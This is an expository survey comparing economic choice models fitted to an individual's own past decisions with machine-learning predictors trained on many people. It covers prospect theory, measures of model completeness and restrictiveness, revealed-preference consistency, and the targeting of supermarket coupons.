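# Predicting one person's choices: models fitted to their own history compared with machine learning trained on many people

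## The prediction task and the two kinds of predictor

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all study how to predict a particular person's choices, such as which of two gambles they will take, how they will split their savings or which brand they will buy. There are two main approaches. One starts from a theory of choice with a few adjustable numbers, or parameters, and fits those numbers to the person's own past decisions. The other trains a flexible machine-learning program on many people's decisions and applies it to that person. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments on risk, where an experimenter can state every prize and probability exactly and ask everyone the same questions.

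Both approaches share the same prediction task. Person i faces a choice problem x, such as choosing between two lotteries or dividing a budget, and gives an answer y. The analyst has a record of earlier problems and answers, and must predict an answer that is not in the record. A prediction rule turns x into a predicted y, and a loss function measures the gap between the prediction and the answer. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes both economic theory and machine learning in these terms. Each searches a set of candidate rules for the one with the smallest average loss on the data. Economists start with a small set whose structure they can interpret, while machine learning starts with a very large set and relies mostly on the data to narrow it down. A rule from either set that takes only x as its input gives every person the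 same prediction for the same problem.

### The standard choice problems

In a binary choice task, participants pick one of two lotteries. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) uses data from 686 people in Israel who did this task. The data come from a public competition in predicting choices. Each person faced 20 to 28 problems, 20 times each, and made 517 decisions on average.

Other experiments ask for a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person values the same as a given lottery. This answer is a number, so it carries more information than a choice between two options. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use 8,906 certainty equivalents from 179 students in Zurich, who all valued the same 50 two-prize lotteries. Half of the lotteries offered gains and half losses.

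The third task is to divide a budget between two risky assets. Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, had 93 people make 50 such choices each. In each round, the participant clicked a point on a line on a screen to set how many tokens went into each of two accounts. The computer then picked one account at random, with known probabilities, and only the tokens in that account counted. The slope of the line, which is the relative price of the two accounts, changed from round to round.

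### Expected utility and cumulative prospect theory

Take a lottery that pays a with probability p and b otherwise, where a is the larger prize and neither is negative. Expected utility theory holds that people weight the utility of each prize by its probability, add up, and choose the option with the highest total. The certainty equivalent (CE) is the sure amount with that same utility:

CE = u⁻¹( p·u(a) + (1 − p)·u(b) )

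A common choice for u is the power function u(z) = z^α, where the single parameter α measures attitude to risk. A person with α = 1 values a lottery at its average payout, and a lower α means more aversion to risk. Someone with α = 0.5 values a coin toss for $100 or nothing at $25.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set out cumulative prospect theory to account for behaviour that expected utility cannot explain, such as buying lottery tickets and insurance at the same time. It changes two things. People value gains and losses from a reference point, instead of final wealth, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. They also respond to distorted probabilities. For two gains the certainty equivalent becomes

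CE = v⁻¹( w(p)·v(a) + (1 − w(p))·v(b) )

where v is the value function, often again z^α for gains, and w is the probability weighting function. One widely used form is

w(p) = δp^γ / ( δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ )

Here γ sets the curvature of the weighting and δ raises or lowers all the weights together. *Theory as data compression* (2026) instead uses the Prelec form, w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ). When w(p) = p, the model reduces to expected utility. With α = 1, δ = 1 and γ = 0.5 in the first form, a 5% chance of $100 is worth about $19 to the person and a 95% chance is worth only about $81, so the same three parameter values make the person risk seeking when the chance of winning is small and risk averse when it is large.

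The "cumulative" part of the theory matters when there are more than two prizes. The theory ranks the gains and gives each one the weight w(chance of doing at least this well) minus w(chance of doing strictly better). Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die roll in which the player wins the face value in dollars if the number is even and loses it if the number is odd. The $6 prize gets w(1/6), the $4 prize gets w(1/3) − w(1/6), and the $2 prize gets w(1/2) − w(1/3). With the parameter values above, those weights are about 0.31, 0.11 and 0.09, though each face has the same probability. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst, but with a separate weighting function.

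### Random forests and neural networks

Neither of the usual machine-learning methods contains any of this. A decision tree splits the lotteries with yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a negative prize or whether p is above 0.3, and predicts the average answer within each resulting group. A random forest grows many such trees, each on a random resample of the data, and averages their predictions. A neural network passes the prizes and probabilities through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit. A network with even one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain if it has enough units. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) cites a network with only 32 units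 that predicts better than the theoretical models, but adds that such networks typically need thousands of data points to do so, while a typical experiment has no more than a few dozen choice problems.

### Model form and data source

The contrast between "a model of this person" and "machine learning on many people" combines two separate differences, the form of the model and the source of its data. The model can be a behavioural model, with a few parameters from a theory of choice, or a black-box learner with no such theory built in. An own-history model is fitted only to the past choices of the person it predicts, while a population-trained learner is fitted to the choices of many people. Either form of model can be fitted to either source of data.

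| | One person's data | Many people's data |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory-based form** | Prospect theory, with separate parameters for each participant | Prospect theory, with one set of parameters for everybody |
| **Flexible form** | A random forest that sees one participant's answers | A neural network that sees everybody's answers |

Existing studies cover all four cells. *How Many Mechanisms?* fits expected value, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory separately to each of its 686 participants. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues fit prospect theory once, to all 179 students together. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) examines how well flexible learners can recover one individual's choice rule from a small sample of their choices. This combination is the least common of the four. Reichman and colleagues describe networks that take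 a pair of gambles and return the probability that members of the sampled population choose each one.

A study that compares prospect theory fitted to each person with a neural network trained on thousands of people varies both the form of the model and the source of its data. If the network predicts better, the theory may have missed a regularity in behaviour, or the other people's answers may have made up for a short personal record. To tell these explanations apart, the analyst needs at least one other combination of form and source, such as prospect theory fitted to the same thousands of people. Some models combine the two sources by training on many people and also taking some of the individual's own answers as input.

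### Three tests that are easy to confuse

"Predicts well on new data" can mean several things, depending on what is new.

- **A new problem for a known person.** The model has seen some of this person's answers and must predict their answer to a problem they have not yet faced.
- **A new person from the same population.** The model has seen other students at the same university, say, and must predict one whose answers it has never seen.
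- **A new population.** The people come from somewhere else, such as another country or another kind of subject pool.

An own-history model can be evaluated only with the new-problem test, because its parameters cannot be estimated without the person's past choices. A population-trained learner can be evaluated with all the tests, but its accuracy on new people is weak evidence of how it would compare with an own-history model on someone who has already answered fifty questions.

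Testing a model on a new population can also change the problems along with the people. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) train models on certainty equivalents from some subject pools and test them on others. Different pools often valued different lotteries, so the researchers repeated the analysis on samples that share one set of lotteries, where only the people differ.

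How a study divides its data determines which test it runs. The standard method is K-fold cross-validation. The analyst splits the data into K equal parts, fits the model on all but one, measures its error on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The average of the K errors estimates the error on fresh data from the same source. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues use ten parts and assign individual answers to them at random, so nearly every student and every lottery appears in both the fitting data and the test data. This suits their aim of measuring how well a theory describes this body of data, but it is none of the three tests above. The analyst has to hold out whole people to run the new-person test, and whole problems to test predictions on problems that no one in the data has faced.

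The same paper also contains a mixed design. The team set aside 71 students and 45 of the 50 lotteries. They used the other students' answers to the remaining five lotteries to form three groups of similar people, then placed each of the 71 in a group based on that student's answers to the same five. They predicted the student's choices in the other 45 lotteries from a model of that group. Each prediction therefore uses only five of the student's own answers, along with other students' answers to the 45 lotteries being predicted.

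### Error, noise ceiling and completeness

For certainty equivalents, the usual loss is squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted and actual answers. If the rule predicts 50 and the person says 40, the loss is 100. The average loss is smallest when the rule predicts the mean answer to each lottery. For binary choices, researchers often use the share of wrong predictions instead.

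No model can bring the error to zero, because people answer the same question differently on different occasions. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach given this inconsistency. Without an estimate of it, a raw error figure is hard to interpret. For example, prospect theory's mean squared error on the Zurich data is 67.38, a typical miss of about eight units of money, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether a better theory could halve it.

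Completeness puts the figure on a scale. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define it as the fraction of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline here is the naive rule that people value each lottery at its average payout, which has an error of 103.81. The 2019 version of the paper takes the best achievable error from a lookup table that predicts the mean answer for each lottery in the training data. With about 179 answers per lottery, those means are fairly accurate, and the table's error is 65.58. Prospect theory therefore reduces the error by 36.43 out of a possible 38.23, or 95%. Expected utility, with an error of 99.67, achieves 11% of the possible reduction. These scores are for two-prize lotteries and could be quite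 different for more complex ones.

### Restrictiveness

A model can score 95% because it has found the right regularity, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026), in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, use made-up data to distinguish these two explanations. They generate many valuation rules at random and keep the minimally plausible ones, in which the certainty equivalent lies between the two prizes and rises when a prize or the chance of the larger prize rises. They then fit the model to each rule as closely as possible.

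restrictiveness = average error of the model's best fits / average error of the baseline on the same rules

A score of 0 means that the model can imitate any plausible behaviour, and a score of 1 means that it does no better than the baseline. Prospect theory with three parameters scores only 0.28 on 25 of the Zurich lotteries, so its 95% completeness is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. In disappointment aversion, a rival model with two parameters, people give extra weight to results below the lottery's certainty equivalent. This model scores 0.47, so it rules out more behaviour than prospect theory, but that includes much of what people do, and its completeness is 27%.

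The original measure needs an explicit list of the rules a model can produce, which is not available for a black-box learner. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, instead give the learner a sample from each imaginary rule and measure how closely it predicts the rest of that rule. With 100 sample lotteries, TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, scores 0.014. Full prospect theory scores 0.123 in this setting, which uses different lotteries from the earlier one and generates the rules differently. Fixing δ at 1 raises prospect theory's score to 0.584 with almost no loss of completeness, and this two-parameter version predicts the real answers nearly as well as TabPFN. The measure is also related to how much a model's error grows on new data, which matters most when there are few observations.

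### Differences between people and within one person

The 65.58 that counts as "best achievable" on the Zurich data is the best for a rule that knows the lottery and nothing about who is answering. An answer by person i to problem x has three parts:

y = m(x) + bᵢ(x) + e

Here m(x) is the population's average answer, bᵢ(x) is this person's steady departure from it, and e is the variation in the same person's answers from one occasion to the next. The best possible rule that ignores the person predicts m(x), and its squared error is the variance of b plus the variance of e. The best possible rule for the individual predicts m(x) + bᵢ(x), and its squared error is only the variance of e. The noise ceiling is therefore higher for predicting one person than for predicting people in general, and a model can nearly reach the lower ceiling without capturing any of the differences between people.

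The gap between the two can be large. When Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups using five of each student's answers, the lookup table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. Measured against the lower error, prospect theory with one set of parameters for everybody would be about 75% complete instead of 95%. This calculation is rough because the two errors come from different test sets. Three groups are also a coarse description of 179 people.

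Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in budget choices, which were strikingly regular within people but differed markedly between them. One participant put nearly equal numbers of tokens into both accounts whatever the prices. Another spent nearly equal amounts on each. If tokens in account 1 cost twice as much as tokens in account 2, the first participant holds half of their tokens in account 1 and the second holds a third. A model that averages the two participants predicts five twelfths, which is wrong for both, although each rule would be easy to learn from a handful of the participant's own choices.

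When choices are binary, a model of average behaviour can lose all information about how individuals differ. Suppose that 60 people in 100 always take lottery A and the other 40 always take B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 matches the population exactly. When used to predict individuals, however, it predicts A for everyone and is wrong about the same 40 people on every repetition, even though one earlier choice from each person would have been enough to predict the rest. All models fitted to choice proportions carry this risk. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that its formulas describe average behaviour and may hide differences in strategy.

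To measure how much of the remaining error is noise within a person, an experimenter has to ask the same person the same question more than once. The Zurich students valued each lottery only once, so their data cannot separate b from e. The competition data come closer because they include 20 answers per person to each problem, but participants saw the outcome after each of those choices, so some changes in their answers may be due to learning.

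## Fitting a behavioural model to one person's past choices

Under expected utility theory with a power utility function, a model fitted to one person's choices has only one free parameter, α, and a single certainty equivalent is enough to determine it.

Take a lottery that pays z with probability p and otherwise nothing. The utility of nothing is zero, so the formula for the certainty equivalent shortens to

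CE = z · p^(1/α)

Suppose a person values a 50% chance of 100 at 36. Then 36 = 100 × 0.5^(1/α), which gives α = ln 0.5 / ln 0.36, or about 0.68. The same α implies that the person will value a 25% chance of 100 at about 13.

The accuracy of this prediction depends on the accuracy of the answer it is based on. If the person had said 26 on a different day, α would be 0.51 and the prediction about 7. If they had said 46, α would be 0.89 and the prediction about 21. An answer that is 28% too high or too low moves the prediction by roughly half or more. The model squares the first answer (0.36² ≈ 0.13) because a 25% chance is 50% squared, and squaring enlarges the error.

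### Noisy choices and the likelihood

More answers reduce the error, but they will rarely agree with one another exactly, so the model also needs a rule for noise. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, describe a standard approach for choices between two options. It combines power utility with a logit rule, which makes the probability of choosing lottery L over a sure amount s depend on the difference in utility:

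P(L) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · (EU(L) − u(s))))

The parameter θ measures how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher utility. At θ = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high θ they almost always choose that option.

Suppose an experimenter offers the same person a 50% chance of 100 or a sure 30, ten times, and the person takes the lottery eight times. When the sure amount is 40, they take the lottery three times out of ten. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to this whole record, for any values of α and θ. If the twenty choices are independent, it is

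Likelihood = P₃₀⁸ · (1 − P₃₀)² · P₄₀³ · (1 − P₄₀)⁷

where P₃₀ and P₄₀ are the model's probabilities of taking the lottery over 30 and over 40. A computer searches for the values of α and θ that make the likelihood as large as possible, usually by working with its logarithm. In this case they are about 0.68 and 1.0, which reproduce the observed 80% and 30%. A risk-neutral person (α = 1) would be about eight times less likely to produce the record, even with the value of θ that suits them best.

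The last step is to put the estimates into the formula for a new problem. If the choice is between a 25% chance of 100 and a sure 10, the model predicts that this person will take the lottery 72% of the time. If the sure amount is 20, the prediction falls to about one time in eight.

A simpler noise rule is a constant error rate, where the person picks the option they prefer except in a fixed share of choices. On the same record, the best-fitting error rate is 25%, because five of the twenty choices go against a valuation of 36. But every α between 0.58 and 0.76 fits equally well, since they all put the lottery's value between 30 and 40. The predicted value of the 25% lottery could therefore be anything from 9 to 16. The logit rule gives a more precise estimate because it also uses how often the person picks each option as evidence of how close the two options are, but this only helps if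 the rule is right. In *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, changing the error rule and the underlying theory led to significantly different descriptions of people's risk preferences.

### Parameters that trade off and problems that reveal little

Even with the right noise rule, very different parameter values can produce nearly the same choices. Olschewski and colleagues give an example with two choice problems from a commonly used set:

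- a 37% chance of 18 and otherwise 41, or a 2% chance of 8 and otherwise 56;
- a 76% chance of 27 and otherwise 47, or a 12% chance of 29 and otherwise 45.

A risk-averse person with α = 0.8 and θ = 0.12 and a risk-seeking person with α = 1.2 and θ = 0.0188 both take the second option 74% of the time in the first problem and 63% of the time in the second. An analyst could not tell them apart from any realistic number of answers to these two problems. But when offered a 50% chance of 100 or a sure 50, the risk-averse person takes the lottery 41% of the time and the risk-seeking person takes it 58% of the time. An analyst who picked the wrong pair of values would fit the past choices well but be wrong about which option the person is more likely to choose in the new problem.

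This happens because α sets the scale of utility as well as its curvature. A higher α makes all the utility differences larger, and a lower θ can cancel that out. *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne) traces strong correlations between parameters to this combination of a value function and a probabilistic choice rule. Rescaling the utilities reduces the correlation. In simulations by Olschewski and colleagues, it also made estimates of θ more accurate but sometimes made estimates of α less accurate.

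Adding parameters creates more trade-offs. The person who values a 50% chance of 100 at 36 might have no curvature in their utility and give the 50% chance a weight of 0.36. That answer alone cannot distinguish this explanation from curved utility. If their weighting function has γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.56, in the first form given earlier, they will value the 25% chance at about 25, nearly twice the 13 that expected utility predicts. Broomell and Kusuma found that some parameter values of cumulative prospect theory are easier to recover than others, and that this depends on the design of the experiment.

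A problem is useful if people with different plausible values of α would choose differently. Preferring a 50% chance of 100 to a sure 5 shows only that α is above 0.23, which is true of nearly everybody. Olschewski and colleagues built a set of useful problems, and in their simulations it gave more accurate estimates than random problems or the sets that researchers commonly use. Researchers don't agree on how many choices to collect. Some have estimated a person's utility function from 10 to 20 choices, others from almost 200.

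If a person's recorded choices never contradict each other, the likelihood keeps rising as θ rises, so the data cannot provide an upper limit on how consistent the person is.

### Answers that change on retest

Using better problems, and more of them, makes the parameter estimates more precise, but people's answers still vary. Olschewski and colleagues report that when participants face the same pair of lotteries twice, they choose the same one only about 75–85% of the time on average. This inconsistency limits how accurate any model's predictions can be, a limit called the noise ceiling. If a person repeats 80% of their choices, and their two answers to each problem are independent draws with the same probabilities, a model can predict at most about 89% of their choices.

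Sifar and Srivastava, in *Over-precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, measured this inconsistency over a longer interval. They gave 58 people 60 choices between a safe and a risky option, and repeated 30 of them at least a week later. The group's answers were stable, with the share of people taking the risky option in each problem correlating at 0.85 between the two occasions. Individuals were much less consistent, with a median Cohen's κ of 0.32, where 0 means a person repeats their answers only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they repeat all of them. For someone who takes the risky option half the time, a κ of 0.32 means giving the same answer in 66% of problems.

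They also fitted two models, cumulative prospect theory and a logistic regression that had won a prediction competition, to one session and used them to predict the other. The predicted shares correlated with the real ones at 0.71 to 0.87, so the better model was about as accurate as the group's own earlier answers. For individual choices, however, κ was only 0.08 to 0.14. These models give everyone the same prediction for a given problem. People's own earlier answers predicted their choices better, with a κ of 0.32, so individuals differ in lasting ways that a model fitted to their own history could capture.

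Some of the inconsistency may also come from differences in the evidence people saw, which the analyst can observe. In a second experiment, 47 people learned about the options by drawing sample outcomes before they chose. κ was 0.33 overall, but above 0.7 on problems where the samples implied almost the same difference in average payout both times.

### Revealed-preference consistency

Revealed-preference tests check whether any stable utility function could have produced the person's choices. Unlike the methods above, they don't require the analyst to assume a particular function. They work well with budget choices, where each decision rules out many alternatives at once.

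Choosing bundle x when bundle y was affordable reveals a preference for x over y. If a person's choices reveal a preference for x over y and for y over z, they also indirectly reveal a preference for x over z. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if the choices reveal a preference for x over y, directly or indirectly, the person never chooses y when x would have cost less. Afriat proved in 1967 that a person's budget choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous and increasing utility function fits all of them.

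Suppose a participant has 100 to spend on tokens in two accounts. In one round, tokens cost 1 in the first account and 2 in the second, and the participant buys 20 and 40 respectively. In another round, the prices are swapped, and the participant buys 40 and 20. In each round, the bundle chosen in the other round would have cost only 80. Each choice therefore reveals a preference for the bundle rejected in the other round, which violates GARP.

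Most people violate GARP at least once over many rounds, so researchers measure how serious the violations are. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It is the largest fraction to which all the budgets can be shrunk, when working out which alternatives the person turned down, so that the contradictions disappear. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) interprets the index as a measure of how much more money the person spends than they need to reach their utility targets. The CCEI of 0.8 in the example corresponds to wasting up to 20% of the money spent.

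Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, used this index to find out where expected utility theory fails. They had 168 students in California each make 50 budget choices among three accounts with equal chances of paying out. Only 16.1% of the students satisfied GARP, but 63.1% had a CCEI above 0.95. The team then calculated the same index under two stricter requirements.

| Requirement on the utility function | Share of students scoring above 0.95 |
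|---|---|
| Any continuous, increasing function | 63.1% |
| It must also respect stochastic dominance | 28.0% |
| It must also have the expected utility form | 16.1% |

Respecting stochastic dominance means never passing up a lottery that offers unambiguously better chances. If both accounts are equally likely to pay out, the participant in the two-account example violates this too, because swapping the two quantities would give them the same chances of the same payouts for 80 instead of 100.

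For 85.1% of the students, the gap between a perfect score and the dominance score was larger than the gap between the dominance score and the expected utility score. Cumulative prospect theory and most other alternatives to expected utility also respect dominance, so they can only explain behaviour in the second, smaller gap. Dembo and colleagues cite a parametric analysis of the same data by Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay with a similar result. Averaged over individuals, expected utility was 85.1% complete and the alternatives 85.2%.

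In the Zurich data, by contrast, prospect theory was far more complete than expected utility, probably because the problems were different. The Zurich lotteries covered a wide range of probabilities, while each account in the Californian experiment always had a one-in-three chance of paying out, which left less for a probability weighting function to explain. The extra parameters of prospect theory may therefore add very little to predictions of one person's budget choices, even though they are essential for predicting how people value small and large chances.

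### From the laboratory to the supermarket

If consistency were a general trait, an analyst could measure it in an experiment and learn how predictable the person is elsewhere. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is, using 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers made 22 choices between two risky accounts, and the researchers also had 24 months of their meat and vegetable purchase records.

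The average CCEI was almost identical in the two settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were uncorrelated, so how consistent someone was about risk did not predict how consistent they were as a shopper. Three other indices gave the same result, including the Houtman-Maks index, which is the largest share of a person's choices that satisfies GARP.

The similar averages are also hard to compare, because a high CCEI is easier to reach when budgets rarely conflict. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets and shuffled their spending shares between rounds. In the experiment, 77% of people were significantly more consistent than their own shuffled choices, compared with only 23% in the supermarket. Prices, promotions, seasons and household needs all change over two years, and a test that assumes fixed preferences counts some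 of those changes as mistakes.

A second experiment, with 302 customers, suggests that the setting matters more than the type of good. Consistency in the risk task correlated at 0.41 with consistency in sharing money with another person and at 0.31 with consistency in choosing between ham and tomatoes. In the purchase records, the correlations in consistency between food categories or between years were all below 0.2.

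Part of the problem is that the index measures individual differences poorly. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) examined eight datasets with more than 1,600 people, comparing scores from two rounds of the same task or from two halves of one task. In their own repeated tests, reliability for the CCEI ranged from 0.28 to 0.63, where values below 0.5 count as poor and values above 0.75 as good. They attribute this mainly to small differences between people. When nearly everyone scores above 0.9, even modest errors can change their ranking. The index also depends only on a person's worst contradiction, so one careless click can change it. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, the CCEI had a test–retest correlation of −0.03, while the Houtman-Maks index, which is less sensitive to a single bad choice,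 reached 0.30.

Consistent people are easier for economic models to predict, so a low CCEI has some use as a warning that predictions may be poor. If a person has a perfect CCEI, some utility function fits their past choices, but the analyst still has to find that function to predict new choices.

### Separate theories or separate parameters

Researchers usually choose one theory and let its parameters vary from person to person. But people may differ more deeply than that, with some avoiding regret and others distorting probabilities. In *To each their own theory*, Peterson, Mancoridis and Griffiths fitted 23 models to each of about 300 people, who had each answered 60 problems five times. The models included expected utility, prospect theory, regret theory and simple rules such as choosing the option with the better worst outcome. The researchers judged each model by its error in predicting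 choices held out from that person's data.

No model was best for everyone, and most were best for at least one person. A mixture model that applies different versions of prospect theory to different problems was best most often, for almost 60 people. Prospect theory and regret theory also did well, and the simple rules did worst.

These counts probably overstate the differences between people. With 23 candidates and a few hundred noisy choices, some models will fit best by chance. When the team first fitted each model to other people's answers to 10,000 problems and then adjusted it to the individual, fewer models accounted for most of the wins, which suggests that some of the earlier variety came from imprecise estimates. Peterson and colleagues accept that noise may explain part of the ranking, but argue that it can't be the main explanation because the leading models would then be very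 similar, and regret theory and prospect theory are not. However, models that assume different psychology can make nearly the same predictions for a particular set of problems, as curved utility and weighted probabilities do for the person who answers 36.

In *The statistical power of individual-level risk preference estimation*, Monroe (2020) simulated people whose true model was known, then tried to recover that model from their choices in two sets of lotteries designed for the purpose. Although there were only two models to choose between, the error rates were far above the usual standards. He concluded that experimenters need either many more choices per person or substantially different choice problems. In *The Welfare Consequences of Individual-level Risk Preference Estimation*, Monroe (2023) adds that such errors distort judgements about which options would be best for the person.

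The evidence for separate parameters is therefore much stronger than the evidence for separate theories. A more convincing test of separate theories would be to divide each person's choices into two sets of problems and see whether the same theory fits best in both.

### Short risk tasks as predictors

Many studies do not fit a model to dozens of choices. They give each participant one short task and calculate a risk parameter from it. Three tasks are especially common:

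- **Holt–Laury:** ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, in which the riskier one gradually becomes more attractive. The point at which the person switches indicates their risk attitude.
- **Investment task:** the person decides how much of a sum to put into a lottery that has a 50% chance of paying 2.5 times the amount invested.
- **Eckel–Grossman:** a single choice from a short list of gambles that run from safe to risky.

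Two online experiments, with 403 and 400 adults, tested how well these tasks predict 32 choices between pairs of lotteries that each participant made in the same session. The Holt–Laury parameter predicted 67% of those choices correctly in the first experiment and 69% in the second. The investment task predicted 67% and 70%. Eckel–Grossman, which was only in the second experiment, predicted 61%. Assuming that everyone picks the lottery with the higher average payout predicted 65% in both. The best task therefore improved on this rule, which ignores differences between people, by less than five percentage points, and Eckel–Grossman did worse than the rule.

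Some participants may not have understood the tasks. Around 30% switched back and forth in the Holt–Laury list, which no single risk parameter can explain. More than a third invested nothing, exactly half or everything. In three extra budget tasks, where every risk-averse person should have chosen the same extreme allocation, a large majority chose something else. This is also a reason to be cautious about consistency scores from budget choices outside student samples.

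The tasks also gave inconsistent results. The correlation between the Holt–Laury and investment parameters was 0.01 in one experiment and −0.05 in the other, although a rule of thumb cited in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* is that measures of the same trait should correlate at 0.5 or more. Even a high correlation would not show that two tasks measure the same preferences, because, as *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* points out, they can rank people in the same order while implying very different preferences for each person. *Context matters* also found that estimates of the risk parameter for the same people differed markedly between elicitation methods. Because an estimate of α depends partly on the kind of question used, an analyst predicting a person's choices between lotteries should, where possible, fit the model to that person's earlier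 choices between lotteries.

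## What a population-trained learner knows about the individual

A learner trained on many people can do no better than predict m(x), the population's average answer to a lottery, unless something in its input distinguishes the person answering from others. With that information, it may also predict some of bᵢ(x), the person's consistent difference from that average.

### Ways of encoding a person

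The analyst can add columns for demographics such as age, income and education. A decision tree can then split on "older than 50" just as it splits on "chance of winning above 0.3". The prediction becomes the average answer of people with those characteristics, so two people who share them always get the same prediction. This also works for someone who wasn't in the training data, as long as the analyst has their demographics.

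A subject identifier is only a label, so its usefulness depends on how the analyst enters it in the model. If it is a number from 1 to 1,000, a tree that splits at a threshold will group person 612 with persons 611 and 613, even if the three have nothing in common. A common alternative is to give each person a dummy variable, which equals 1 for that person's choices and 0 for everyone else's. In a logistic regression, the dummy raises or lowers the person's predicted probability of accepting any gamble. The model can estimate a separate sensitivity to losses for that person only if the analyst also includes the dummy multiplied by the size of the loss. Trees and neural networks can learn such interactions without the analyst specifying them, but only with enough of that person's choices.

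Another way to use the identifier is to learn a vector, or embedding, for each person. The network stores this list of perhaps 32 or 200 numbers and joins it to the description of the lottery. The numbers start at random values, and training adjusts them along with the network's other weights, so people who choose alike tend to end up with similar vectors. The network's predictions for person 612 can then draw on similar people's answers to lotteries that person 612 never faced.

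Summary features describe a person's past choices directly, such as the share of gambles they accepted or the share of their purchases that were discounted. The learner uses data from many people to estimate how these figures relate to later choices, and can apply the result to anyone with a record. But the analyst has to decide in advance what to summarise. With a language model, the analyst can skip this step by putting the record itself in the prompt.

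| Information about the person | What the learner can predict | Someone absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| None | The population's average answer | Works |
| Demographics | The average answer of similar people | Works |
| Identifier | The person's own tendencies | Fails, because the label is new |
| Summary of past choices | The average answer of people with similar records | Works once they have made some choices |
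| Learned vector | The person's own tendencies, helped by people who choose alike | Needs a new vector, fitted to their first choices |

### Identifiers and demographics

For people in the training data, a learner could in principle use an identifier for each person instead of demographics, because a person's age and income are the same in all their choices. But the learner has to estimate each person's tendencies from a limited number of answers.

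A simple calculation shows how many answers that might take. Suppose the learner already knows m(x), and each person departs from it by the same amount b on every problem. Let b have a variance of 40 across people, and let the noise in a single answer have a variance of 60. A rule that ignores the person has a squared error of 100. If demographics account for a tenth of the variance in b, they reduce the error to 96. If the learner instead averages the person's departures over n past answers, the error is

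60 + 60/n

Predicting from one past answer gives an error of 120, which is worse than ignoring the person. With two answers the error falls to 90, which is better than predicting from demographics, and with ten it falls to 66. The variances in this example are invented, but whenever demographics explain little of how people differ, a few of the person's own choices will predict better than demographics do.

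In *The Value of "Who" and "What" When Predicting Choice Under Risk*, Ellis compared how well expected utility theory and machine-learning models predicted real choices outside the training data. The data are representative of the Dutch population and include demographics and subject identifiers. Ellis removed one or both to imitate analysts with different amounts of information. Both kinds of information significantly improved predictions over choice data alone, and identifiers improved them more than demographics did. Expected utility was competitive with machine learning overall, and outperformed it on people whose choices were consistent with maximising a utility function in which more money is always better. Results varied little between demographic groups.

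Ellis's seminar abstract gives these rankings but not the size of the differences, so demographics may have been nearly as good as identifiers or far behind. The abstract does not name the dataset, but its description fits the experiment in *Who Is (More) Rational?* by Choi, Kariv and colleagues, where each participant made 25 choices about dividing a budget between two accounts. The participants came from a Dutch panel of more than 2,000 households. If Ellis used these data, each identifier linked a choice to at most 24 others by the same person, which would be plenty under the assumptions of the calculation above.

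The result for consistent people has a plausible explanation. Expected utility cannot reproduce choices that contradict every stable utility function, whereas a flexible learner can pick up regular mistakes. When someone makes few such mistakes, the theory's restrictions do little harm to its predictions and leave fewer parameters to estimate. Ellis (2023), in *Microeconomic Model Analyses*, earlier found a similar pattern among nearly 1,000 people, in which the economic model's lead widened as choices became more consistent.

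An identifier helps predict choices only for people whose past choices are recorded. For a new customer or participant, the analyst may have only demographics.

### Purchase histories and coupon profits

In *Optimal Price Targeting*, Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021) tested the same kinds of information by how much money a brand could earn by using them to target supermarket coupons. Their data covered 22 months, in which 581 households in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, made 95,949 shopping trips and bought mayonnaise 3,394 times. The task was to decide which households Hellmann's should give a coupon cutting the price from $4.79 to $3.00. The researchers trained their models on the first 15 months and evaluated the resulting coupon policies on the last seven, with the same households in both periods.

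Nobody had offered these coupons, so the team estimated profits from ordinary price changes in the stores. They counted only visits when the household faced the price that the policy recommended for it, and weighted each visit by one over the probability of that price. In one of the two chains, the regular price applied on 83% of the visits in the evaluation data, so a visit at the regular price gets a weight of about 1.2 and a visit at the discount gets about 5.9. The weighting makes up for how rarely discounts occurred, and the profit estimate does not depend on the demand model that produced the policy. The method does assume that the timing of discounts was unrelated to demand. The team found no sign that customer characteristics, rival prices or the month predicted discounts.

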